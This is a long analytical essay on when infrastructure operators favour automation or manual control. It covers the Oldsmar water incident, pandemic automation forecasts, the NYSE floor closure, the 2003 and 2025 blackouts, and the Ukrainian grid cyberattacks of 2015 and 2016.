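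The FBI's statement is narrower than Braithwaite's, because a lack of evidence for an intruder does not prove that the employee changed the setting. Braithwaite, as a former city manager, also has some reason to prefer an account in which nobody broke into the plant. But the original account relied heavily on one employee's report, and the FBI no longer supports it, so Oldsmar shouldn't count as a confirmed attack through remote access.

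The Oldsmar incident does show how operators and governments respond when they believe someone has broken in, even if no one has. The city cut off remote access within days, long before anyone had established what happened. In March 2023, the same month as Braithwaite's talk, an Environmental Protection Agency official mentioned Oldsmar in a call announcing new cybersecurity requirements for water systems, CyberScoop reported.

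### Forecasts of automation, and what followed

In 2020 many economists expected the pandemic to speed up automation across the economy because machines don't catch viruses. Leduc and Liu (2020) examined this argument in a formal model in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

In Leduc and Liu's model, firms can fill a job with a worker or automate it, and finding a worker takes time. To represent the risk of further outbreaks, the model makes workers' future productivity more uncertain without lowering its expected level. This makes robots more attractive, because outbreaks don't affect their output. But the uncertainty also reduces spending throughout the economy, and firms that expect fewer sales gain less from buying any new machine. On balance, Leduc and Liu found that uncertainty about workers' productivity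 stimulates automation, other things being equal, and that the added automation softens the fall in demand.

The result depends on firms having technology that can automate the work, and NYISO had no system ready to take over from its operators in 2020. The model also covers the whole economy, where a typical firm might run a factory or a warehouse.

A second forecast came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in September 2020. *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?* (2020) used employment surveys to examine losses of automatable jobs, especially jobs that could not be done from home or carried a high risk of infection. It forecast that most job losses in the pandemic would be temporary. But a similar analysis of the recession that began in 2007 suggested that losses of automatable jobs could become permanent during the recovery.

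The pandemic gave firms a reason to automate, but early data suggest that automation slowed in the United States. American imports of industrial robots fell by 3 percent in 2020, as travel bans and quarantines made new machinery harder to install. Routine jobs, which machines replace most easily, had been shrinking as a share of American employment for decades. On the pre-pandemic trend, they would have made up about 40.9 percent of employment in May 2021. The actual share was about 41.4 percent, or roughly a million more routine jobs than expected. This share is an indirect measure of automation, however, because it also changes when restaurants close or factories reopen.

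Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, and had 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026). American firms installed 38,000, also up 11 percent. The federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) describes this as a recovery, which means that American installations had been falling at some point in the years after the pandemic. This growth is weak evidence for an effect of COVID-19, because it came five years later, after a dip, and wages, subsidies and better robots could all have produced it.

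These figures also leave out most of the automation that matters to infrastructure. The federation defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves along at least three axes, which in practice is usually a mechanical arm. The count therefore excludes the PLC at a well and the software in a grid control room.

### The empty trading floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) offers a more direct test, because it already had a working electronic system and could remove the people from its floor almost overnight. Electronic trading made up about 80 percent of its volume before the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). The floor still had brokers, who carried out orders for clients, and designated market makers, who were required to keep trading orderly in the stocks assigned to them.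 On March 23, 2020, the day NYISO's operators moved into their trailers, the exchange closed its floor after people there tested positive for the virus. The market makers kept working remotely, but the floor brokers could no longer trade. Earlier closures, such as the one after the attacks of September 11, 2001, had stopped all trading on the exchange, so it had never run without its floor.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what the floor contributed. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after would mislead, because share prices crashed before the closure and rebounded after it. They therefore compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. This method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the closure as

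(NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Anything that hit both exchanges equally, such as general panic, cancels out.

Trading in NYSE stocks got worse by this measure, as pricing errors grew and spreads, the gaps between the prices at which investors could buy and sell, widened. University at Buffalo (2023), Roesch's university, puts the increase in pricing errors at 2 to 6 percent. The loss was modest, and the exchange kept working throughout. Brogaard and colleagues also studied two partial reopenings that differed in their details, and concluded that meeting in person helps traders pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can let a broker use some judgment.

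The end-of-day auction, by contrast, became more predictable when the floor closed. The exchange sets its official closing prices in this auction at 4:00 p.m., and most investors must enter their orders by 3:50. Floor brokers could enter or cancel a special order type, the "D-Order", until seconds before the close. In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) studied how well the information the exchange publishes during those last minutes predicts the auction's result. On a typical day before the closure, the exchange had matched buyers and sellers for about 56 percent of the auction's final volume by 3:55. With the floor closed, that share rose to 84 percent, and the gap between the indicated price at 3:55 and the final price shrank by more than a percentage point relative to Nasdaq. When the floor reopened on May 26, the matched share fell back to 55 percent.

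The effect on closing prices was less clear. They moved further from the last regular trading price while the floor was closed, an apparent deterioration, but the change only partly reversed when the floor reopened, so Hu and Murphy doubt that the closure caused it. Roesch, by contrast, says that auction quality declined.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Brogaard and colleagues found a benefit in having people on the floor during the day. Much of what Hu and Murphy found in the auction probably comes from a rule that let floor brokers act later than everyone else. The exchange could give that privilege to computers, or take it away from people, without changing who stands on the floor. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privilege may partly subsidize firms that also have to keep spreads narrow during the day, in which case both sets of results could be true.

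Both studies are weakened by using Nasdaq for comparison, because it lists many technology companies, while more of the companies on the NYSE faced disrupted supply chains in 2020. NYSE shares may therefore have become harder to price for reasons unrelated to the floor. This difference does not easily explain the reversal in the matched share on the day the floor reopened. Because the market makers kept working remotely, the experiment tested the value of a shared room and of the floor brokers' role rather than comparing people with machines across the whole exchange.

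The New York Stock Exchange brought people back to its trading floor as soon as it could do so with masks, temperature checks and plexiglass. According to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, about 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on May 26, and some market makers followed on June 17. On the first day, D-Orders, which floor brokers handle, made up 19.1 percent of the closing auction, compared with an average of 32.9 percent before the closure. A quarter of the brokers therefore handled more than half of the usual share. The exchange's share of all U.S. stock trading fell during the closure and had partly recovered by the end of June, although Nasdaq's share also fell for a while.

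Two months of fully electronic trading had shown that the exchange could run without its floor. But Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Order fees earned it an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018, so it had a commercial reason to bring the brokers back whether or not they improved prices.

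## Blackouts that moved faster than operators

The pandemic gave grid operators weeks to prepare, but a disturbance on the grid can spread in seconds, and extra staff can't help if none of them can act in that time. The blackouts in the United States and Canada on August 14, 2003, and in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, show how speed can favor automation even when the control room is fully staffed and nobody has tampered with the controls. Investigators found no evidence of sabotage in the first, IT World Canada reported, and they traced the second to poor voltage control.

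### From a tenth of a second to most of a day

A grid has to keep its frequency and voltage within narrow limits. Frequency is normally 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe, and it falls when customers draw more power than generators produce. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and other equipment but delivers no net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. If frequency or voltage strays too far, protective relays disconnect lines, generators or customers.

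| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A relay and breaker clear a short circuit on a major line | about 0.1 seconds |
| Spain, 2025: from the loss of solar plants near Badajoz to separation from France | 5 seconds |
| Spain, 2025: from the start of the final voltage rise to the first large disconnection | 57 seconds |
| Control-room software updates its list of risks | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Ohio, 2003: from sending staff to a substation to the start of the uncontrolled cascade | 18 minutes |
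| North American limit in 2003 for making the grid secure again after losing a line | 30 minutes |
| Spain, 2025: restoring the transmission grid | about 15.5 hours |

The first figure is typical of modern equipment, and most of the others come from the investigations of the two blackouts. The interval for the software comes from *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American nonprofit. EPRI points out that operators who switch equipment too fast for this software to keep up may put the grid at high risk without knowing it.

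A worker who has to drive to a substation cannot affect what happens within a minute. An operator at a screen might, but only by sending a command almost immediately, before the software has calculated the command's effects.

### Ohio, 2003

The 2003 blackout began slowly. FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost three major lines between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., but the outage did not spread out of control until about 4:06. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found that all three lines had touched overgrown trees. The first was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load when it failed. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

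FirstEnergy's operators knew almost nothing of this because their alarm software had stopped working at 2:14 p.m. without warning. Technicians restarted the servers, but they didn't know that the alarms had failed, and there is no sign that they told the control room about their work. When the neighboring utility AEP called at 2:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 3:19 and got much the same answer. Like the operators at Trygar's wastewater plant, they took the lack of alarms to mean that the system was healthy. It was 3:42 before one of them told the technicians that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

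The regional coordinator responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's grid also had software problems, and it did not discover the loss of the first line until that evening, after the blackout.

So for the first hour the operators lacked information more than time. The rules gave them 30 minutes after the first failure to make the grid secure again, and the second line failed after 26. They could have relieved the lines by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. The task force modeled a cut of 500 megawatts before 3:41, then a further 500. This might not have saved the third line, which was already hitting a tree, but in the model it kept the next important line, Sammis-Star, in service. But FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its plan for rotating outages relied on calling people out to work the switches. It sent staff to one substation at 3:48, 18 minutes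 before Sammis-Star failed.

The blackout began to spread quickly when a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line. This type of relay divides voltage by current to estimate the distance to a short circuit, and it disconnects the line if the result is low enough. A heavily loaded line with sagging voltage also gives a low result, so the relay tripped even though Sammis-Star had no short circuit. Relays on other lines in Ohio and Michigan then tripped for the same reason, and within about seven minutes the blackout had reached New York and Ontario. It left 50 million people without power, according to Electricity Forum's *Ohio company at heart of blackout*.

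These relays operated as their owners had set them, and they spread the outage much faster than any person could have. Automatic disconnections also helped contain it by separating the failing area from its neighbors. The blackout hit an area that accounted for only about 10 percent of the demand on the eastern North American grid.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations and considered mandatory reliability standards the most important. Some of the recommendations called for wider use of automatic protection. The task force noted that northern Ohio had few automatic safety nets, whereas some other regions had schemes that disconnect customers when voltage falls too low. Such a scheme would have been useful in Ohio even while events were moving slowly, because it works without anyone noticing the problem.

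Other recommendations were meant to help people act, through better training and certification, better real-time displays, and protection from liability or retaliation for operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines. In February 2004 NERC, the standards body, told control rooms to give their operators at least five days of emergency training and drills a year. It also had owners review the relays that respond to heavy load as if it were a short circuit, and a later standard limited when they may trip, which made some automatic equipment less ready to act.

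NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of the people and organizations responsible for the alarm software and the trees, rather than to the software or trees themselves. That explanation seems right for the hour before 4:06, but it would be little help to an operator in the seven minutes after.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The Iberian blackout left operators much less time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, presents the work of a 49-member panel led by experts from Austria and Hungary, which found no single cause but described a clear sequence of events.

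Shortly after noon, power on the European grid began to swing back and forth between regions. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines inside the country. These steps also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. The voltage began climbing again at 12:32:00 p.m. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and a further 928 megawatts disconnected elsewhere within two seconds. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused the next. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its ordinary power lines to France and Morocco.

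According to the panel's final report, quoted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that blacked out two countries was too brief to count.

Spain's main tool for lowering voltage was a set of shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E describes them as manually operated, meaning a person had to decide on each connection and disconnection. EPRI found that operators disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines within one ten-minute period that day, a pace that suggests they sent the commands remotely from a control room. In all, they carried out more than 100 switching actions that morning.

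At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage too low, and manual switching was too slow to reconnect it in the final minute.

It is harder to settle whether faster switching would have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that reactors could not make up for power plants that failed to adjust their reactive power as the rules required. Unlike a reactor, which is either on or off, a generator can vary its contribution continuously. EPRI put more emphasis on the lack of automatic switching and the operators' reliance on many manual actions. Both had an interest in the question, since Red Eléctrica runs the reactors, and Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants, paid for EPRI's review.

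The panel found fault with both conventional and renewable plants. Several conventional plants had absorbed less reactive power than expected. Wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage, so the voltage rose when they cut their output. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. Part of that reserve could have come from automatic reactors, from power plants that performed better, or from operators connecting more reactors beforehand. But pv magazine reported that the operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Operators in Ohio had also lacked real-time information about their grid.

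Spain also had little voltage margin, because its rules let the main grid reach 435 kilovolts at times and only required some generators to stay connected up to that same level. A lower limit would have given operators more time to respond without any added automation. More inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency, would not have given them that time. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the panel found that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe, although many commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it.

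Automatic protection caused much of the damage here too. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so with no delay to let a brief spike pass. The emergency scheme that cuts off customers when frequency falls then worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers when the voltage is already too high tends to raise it further.

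Other grids already had better automatic switching. EPRI reports that the French grid operator uses it on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended automatic control of reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker recommendation, that grid operators study the problem and consider a common European approach. The recommendations are voluntary.

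### What Spain changed

Spain's binding changes focused on power plants. On June 12, 2025, less than seven weeks after the blackout, the energy regulator CNMC approved a new procedure for voltage control. Red Eléctrica had held a webinar on the planned service in January 2024, so the idea predates the blackout, though the blackout probably made the work more urgent.

The compulsory part of the procedure, as revised by CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026), is modest. Large conventional plants must keep the voltage at their connection within a set range. Wind and solar plants usually still have to keep reactive power within a range tied to their output, which is close to the arrangement that failed in 2025.

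The real change is in a paid service that plants can choose to join. Red Eléctrica sends a target for voltage or reactive power, and the plant's control center must pass it on within five seconds. For most target changes, the plant then has two minutes to deliver 90 percent of the adjustment. A plant following a voltage target must also respond automatically when the voltage at its connection changes, delivering 90 percent of that response within 20 seconds unless other regulations set a different limit.

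On April 28, a plant reacting by itself within 20 seconds could have absorbed reactive power during the 57-second rise before the first large disconnection. A new target from the control room could easily have come too late, and neither would have helped much in the last five seconds. The new service is therefore useful more for the controller at the plant than for its link to Red Eléctrica.

Spain's real-time voltage control service went live on March 17, 2026, according to SMM's *'Red Eléctrica' Launches Real-Time Voltage Control for Renewables in Spain* (2026). By June 22, plants with 22 of a possible 63 gigawatts of capacity had qualified. Only 8 of those 22 gigawatts came from the category that covers renewables, cogeneration and waste.

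CNMC responded with more money. It doubled the basic payment from €1 to €2 per megavar-hour, the unit of reactive energy, with the new rates to apply by January 2027. A solar plant that helps at night has to buy electricity to run its equipment, so it will get more, according to the formula

payment = 0.05 × 1.15 × p + 5

where p is the hourly market price of electricity. At €60 per megawatt-hour, that comes to €8.45 per megavar-hour. If 70 gigawatts of plants joined, CNMC estimated, the service would cost roughly €214 million a year.

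CNMC also created a simpler option for plants that can hold a target but can't receive new ones in real time. Red Eléctrica will change their targets by email, with at least four hours' notice. A plant that holds a voltage target under this option must still respond to voltage changes within seconds. The option is voluntary for now, but the procedure allows a future rule to make it compulsory for some plants.

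Other measures slowed the disturbances rather than speeding up the response. According to CNMC (2025), Red Eléctrica told renewable, waste and cogeneration plants on October 1, 2025 how gradually to change their output when their schedules changed. The grid also relied on gas plants that ran partly to control voltage. This precaution is expensive, and CNMC hopes the new service will reduce its use.

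The procedure covers the reactors in general terms, requiring Red Eléctrica to manage its equipment so that voltage stays within legal limits. Red Eléctrica said in March 2026 that many of the panel's recommendations were already in place or on the way, Enlit reported.

### Restarting a dead grid

The collapse took less than 90 seconds, but Spain's transmission grid was not fully back until about 4 a.m. the next day. Most power stations need electricity from outside to run their pumps and fans before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators have to begin with a few "black-start" units, often hydroelectric, that can start from their own batteries or diesel engines. They use these to energize a line, add customers in small blocks, and build an island of working grid. Then they match its frequency and voltage to those of a neighboring island and join the two. If they add too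 many customers at once, the island can collapse and they have to start again.

Several of these attempts failed in Spain, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighboring areas. According to Power Magazine, the reasons included black-start units that were hard to start, solar and wind plants that nobody could control and that destabilized the small islands, and telephone failures at some distribution companies and power stations. France and Morocco helped by supplying power.

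The panel's recommendations for restoration mostly concern people and their preparation. They include realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint exercises for the companies involved, and voice communications that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. Automatic controls could take over more of the sequence, and better control of small solar plants would help, but each island starts in a different condition and the companies have to agree on what to do next. They also have hours to do so, so there is less to gain from automating their decisions.

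### Dividing the work by speed

Within the first minute, only equipment that measures local conditions and acts by itself can respond reliably. People still determine what it does by choosing the relay settings, the voltage targets and the customers to disconnect. In both blackouts some of those choices were wrong, and the equipment carried them out before anyone could intervene. Faster automation therefore makes the engineers who check these settings more valuable. In Acemoglu's terms, it complements their labor, even if it replaces some of the switching that operators used to do.

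Over the next half hour, operators can do a lot if they have accurate information about the grid and the authority to cut off customers. How often they get that half hour depends on decisions made long before, such as how close to its limits the grid may run. Spain could have given its operators more time by setting a lower voltage limit or keeping more plants on standby, but this would have cost more. Automation can be cheaper, which is partly why CNMC wants wind and solar plants to take over voltage control from gas plants.

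The hypothesis that speed favors automation holds for both blackouts, but for fewer tasks than the size of the disasters might suggest. Automatic voltage control removes a human decision that would come too late anyway. It does not remove the steps in restarting a grid that must wait for people. The same test, whether a person could act in time, applies to claims that cyber defense must run at machine speed.

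## The attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016

On December 23, 2015, dispatchers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors had about an hour to react, far longer than Spain's grid operators had in April 2025, and they could see what was happening. The time and visibility did not help much because attackers were operating the dispatchers' own controls. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. An attack on Kyiv a year later suggested that attackers could plan for this manual recovery.

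### An hour without control

Kyivoblenergo, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo each deliver electricity to a region of Ukraine. Months before the 2015 attack, intruders got into the companies' office networks through emails with infected attachments. They collected passwords, used them to reach the control systems, and studied the software and equipment there.

Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the afternoon's events for the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*. The attackers opened the first company's breakers at 3:30 p.m. and the second's a minute later, then reached the third at about 4:00. Dispatchers watched the cursor move across their screens by remote control and recorded a video of it. At Kyivoblenergo, the attackers instead sent commands from their own computer, according to Idaho National Laboratory's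 *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

At 4:10 p.m. staff at one company disabled the administrator account the attackers were using, but the attackers had a second one. The staff then shut down the whole SCADA system, and finally the remote connection. One company blocked remote access in time to save a single substation. In total, the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

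An automated defense would have needed a way to tell the attackers from the dispatchers, because opening a breaker is an ordinary command, as two of the investigators point out (Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*). The login system asked only for a user name and password. It did not react when many users connected at once from unfamiliar addresses, according to Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*. An automatic check might have blocked some of those logins. Even an attack through a company's automation can therefore be a reason to add automation that monitors logins, rather than automation that operates breakers.

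The attackers had also planned to hinder the recovery. They overwrote the built-in software of the converters that translated commands from the SCADA network for the substations' equipment. The manufacturer couldn't repair the converters, so even a dispatcher with a clean computer could not have closed those breakers remotely. The attackers also wiped workstations and servers and scheduled the backup power supplies to switch off. One control center lost its backup power at 6 p.m.

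Meanwhile, thousands of fake calls flooded the companies' telephone lines. E-ISAC thinks they were meant mainly to frustrate customers. But Kyivoblenergo later said that the calls slowed its response, because without its SCADA screens it relied on customers to report where the power was out.

Most of this account comes from the companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that an American government team interviewed their staff and found that the stories agreed, but couldn't independently examine the technical evidence. E-ISAC's investigators saw some of the technical data and considered the attack confirmed. In 2021 the US government attributed it to Russian state hackers.

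### Closing the breakers by hand

Taking SCADA offline kept the attackers from opening more breakers, but it also left the dispatchers unable to close any, so they sent technicians to the substations. According to a January 2016 analysis by the security training organization SANS, the technicians switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and then closed the breakers to restore power. Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all of its 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m., about three and a half hours after the attack began. Restoring power elsewhere took up to six hours.

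This was manual operation only in a narrow sense, because automatic protective relays still protected the crews' work. The attackers had left the relays alone, so if a crew closed a breaker onto a damaged line, a relay could disconnect the line again.

Keeping the power on takes less work than restoring it. The SANS analysis notes that many SCADA systems have failed without causing an outage, because a closed breaker stays closed until something opens it. The extra work comes at the next fault or planned repair, when someone has to drive to the site and do the switching that a dispatcher used to do remotely.

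The three companies were still running under "constrained operations" in late February 2016, when the US government first published its account. Idaho National Laboratory says the companies couldn't operate their substation breakers remotely more than two months after the attack. Lee and Conway say the companies lost automation for almost a year, and they object to calling the six-hour recovery a success for the defenders.

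Distrust only partly explains the manual operation. Staff shut down a SCADA system that was still working because they distrusted it, and Sobczak and Behr report that the companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks. But the ruined converters would have forced crews to the substations even if the companies had trusted their networks. The shutdown on the first evening is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis that distrust favors manual operation than the months that followed. E-ISAC advises utilities to consider how many spare devices they would need after such an attack, and a stock of converters might have shortened the manual period considerably.

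### Automation as a target

E-ISAC's analysis, by three SANS experts, called the companies "particularly interesting targets" because their automation let someone open breakers at many substations remotely. This is an inference from the equipment, and the analysis says the reason the attackers chose these companies is still debated. The attackers also got into three other organizations, some outside the power industry, but did not disrupt their operations.

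Remote control made the attack far easier. To do the same thing by hand, the attackers would have needed people inside more than 50 substations at nearly the same time. A utility installs remote control so that it doesn't have to send people to all those places, and an intruder who takes over the system doesn't have to send them either. Michael Assante, one of the three SANS experts, told E&E News in 2016 that centralizing control brings large benefits but also "lets the bad guys do the same thing."

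### Old equipment and experienced crews

American officials and journalists soon attributed the quick recovery to manual operation. E&E News reported that Ukraine's substations still had Soviet-era manual controls and that crews knew how to use them. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, credited the people who got into trucks, knew where to go and found the breakers. On this view, a more automated American utility might have taken longer to restore power.

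There is good evidence that the crews still knew how to run the grid manually. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate, say the operators had kept the skill because they used it after lightning strikes and equipment failures. Ukrainian crews had many outages to practice on, including those from electricity rationing during much of the decade after independence.

The age of the equipment probably mattered less than whether crews had a control at the breaker that worked without the network. New equipment can have such a control, and old equipment can lack one, like the "hand" switches in American water plants that send their signal through the PLC. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that outdated, unpatched systems were critical to the attackers' ability to cut the power. Its main example is a relay from the 2016 attack, for which the manufacturer had issued a patch in 2015.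 The argument fits the 2015 attack poorly, because E-ISAC found no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw. They used stolen passwords and the ordinary functions of the software.

Marcus Sachs, the chief security officer of NERC, saw another weakness in the old grid. He told ASIS International (2017), a professional association for security managers, that much of it followed the same Soviet model as Russia's, so equipment and operating methods were similar across the country. This may have helped the attackers understand the substations, but it didn't help them much in the control rooms, where they had to learn three different management systems.

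The outage was also shorter because the attackers opened breakers but did not wreck transformers or lines, which left little heavy equipment to repair. The attack cut only about 130 megawatts of load. Temperatures that day reached the 50s Fahrenheit in much of the country, unusually mild for December, so a few hours without power put fewer people at risk.

Robert Lee, one of E-ISAC's three analysts and the head of the security company Dragos, thought the American grid would be harder to black out than Ukraine's because it was "more hardened", according to eWeek's *Attacks on Ukrainian Power Providers Hold Lessons for the Future*. But at an event at Harvard's Belfer Center, Lee and the security researcher known as Mudge said that restoring power after a widespread failure would be much harder in the United States. SANS likewise warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable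 to restore large parts of their systems the way Ukraine's utilities did.

Marty Edwards, who ran the government's response team for industrial control systems, offered a more specific reason when he told E&E News that a utility with staff in one small region can keep some manual control more easily than one scattered across several states. Suppose, hypothetically, that each substation takes a crew 90 minutes, including the drive. One crew can then cover four substations in six hours, and 13 crews can cover about 50. If an attack hits 500 substations and there are still only 13 crews, the last customers wait more than two days. A large utility normally has more crews too, so the wait depends on how many affected substations each qualified crew has to cover. Automation tends to raise that number, because a utility that can switch remotely needs fewer people to do it on site.

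American utilities have not lost these skills entirely, however. They restore power after hurricanes every year, often with thousands of workers borrowed from other companies, although people who repair lines aren't always qualified to switch equipment in a substation. A federal review of nine utilities in January 2016 found that all had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, but suggested many improvements. Regulators later studied how utilities would restore power without SCADA. Tom Fanning, chief executive of the utility Southern Company, said that the industry could run the grid manually and added, "We used to do it," which suggests that manual operation was no longer routine.

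The industry has since treated manual operation as a skill it could lose. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents large American utilities, has a program, informally called the "MacGyver Project", for operating the grid without its digital systems. According to Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, the program includes keeping the pistol-grip handles that let a person work a breaker directly.

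Assante and two colleagues had gone further in 2015, before the attack, and argued for putting more people and non-programmable backup controls on the most important equipment. They recalled a worker called "Fred", who used to sleep at the substation with a dog and change settings when told to. After the attack, members of Congress proposed a study of such controls, and the proposal later became law. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, thought that pursuing a manual mode at the expense of better cyberdefenses would be "a step backward" and that the effort would be better put into patches and safer software.

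The experts' agreement that American utilities would recover more slowly is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee, Assante and their SANS colleagues wrote or shaped much of the early analysis, so the assessments are not independent. They also worked for organizations that sell security products or training. Their reasoning is plausible, but they offered no measured recovery times from comparable American utilities. The claim seems most likely to hold for a large utility with few field staff per substation, and least likely for a compact one that still practices switching by hand.

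### The 2016 attack and the relays

On December 17, 2016, attackers cut power to about a fifth of Kyiv's residents, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). This time they struck the high-voltage transmission grid, and their malware, which researchers call Industroyer or CrashOverride, could operate substation equipment by itself. Lee and Conway say the 2015 attack took 20 people about 45 minutes, and the new malware could do the same work in 45 seconds. The transmission company, Ukrenergo, switched to manual control and restored power in a little over an hour.

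The Kyiv attack created pressure toward both automation and manual control, but at different times, so it need not contradict the hypothesis. No dispatcher could have stopped the malware within 45 seconds, so only an automatic defense could have limited the damage. Restoring power was slow enough for people to do by hand, and they had good reason to distrust the control system and stay off the network. An operator might therefore respond to such an attack by adding automatic defenses and keeping manual controls for recovery.

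But the malware also contained a tool that could make the recovery dangerous. The tool was meant to make a type of Siemens protective relay stop responding, which wasn't necessary for opening breakers and causing a blackout. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes an explanation that Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, proposed in 2019.

Slowik interprets the blackout as the first stage of the planned attack. The malware would open the breakers and then delete files that the operators needed to control the substation from their computers. The operators would then restore power by hand, as their colleagues had in 2015, but the malware would already have disabled the relays.

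A crew that closes a breaker usually can't be sure how much current will flow through the line. If the current is too high, because of a fault or for some other reason, a relay normally reopens the breaker almost at once. With the relay disabled, the current could damage transformers and other equipment before anyone at the site could react. Replacing such equipment can take months, and Slowik thought the outage could then have lasted for months or longer, compared with six hours in 2015.

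None of this happened. The tool contained errors and failed to disable the relays, and the attackers reached fewer control devices than the hundreds they had intended to disrupt. Slowik also cautioned that other safeguards might have prevented physical damage even if the tool had worked.

Analysts have inferred the attackers' purpose from their code and the order of its steps. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) gives a more modest explanation, that the attackers wanted to prevent automatic restoration and make it harder to re-energize the grid by hand. Dragos, which sells security for control systems, benefits when customers worry about physical destruction. Still, if the attackers wanted only a short blackout, it is hard to explain why they wrote a tool to attack relays, since the breakers were already open. Under either explanation, the attackers expected people to come and restore the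 power.

This is the main objection to treating manual fallback as safe in itself. The 2015 crews could work quickly because they could rely on the relays. If attackers have tampered with the relays, a fast crew may do more damage than a slow one. It would be safer to check that each relay is running with the right settings before closing the breaker, and a relay that has stopped responding might need a manual restart. These checks take time and specialists, so they would reduce the speed that was the main attraction of the Ukrainian response.

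The objection is also a stronger argument for older equipment than the 2015 attack was. An electromechanical relay works with coils and moving parts instead of software, so it can't receive a malicious command over a network. Assante and colleagues had already praised such relays for their reliability. Replacing every digital relay would mean losing advantages such as more flexible protection and records of what happened during a fault. But it might be worthwhile to keep a few simple relays on equipment that would take months to replace.

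Sometimes the safest manual action is to leave the power off. Lee and Conway say that a utility that detects tampering might reasonably shut down a line, as American utilities do when wildfire risk is high. CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Such a plan would have to cover when crews should wait, as well as how to switch equipment by hand.

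### Ukraine's grid after the attacks

Ukraine did not permanently return to operating its grid by hand. According to Lee and Conway, the three distribution companies worked without their automation for almost a year because they had lost it. The experience does not appear to have persuaded them to give up remote control, and nobody seems to have adopted the arrangement as a model. Manual operation remained a useful fallback, and Ukrenergo relied on it in December 2016.

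The next major malware attack on Ukraine's grid came in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, when attackers tried to use a new version of Industroyer against substations. UC Santa Cruz describes it as an attempt to combine cyber and physical attacks. Ukraine's computer emergency response team said it had stopped the attack. Like its predecessor, the malware sent commands to remotely controlled equipment, so it would not have worked against substations that only people on site could operate.

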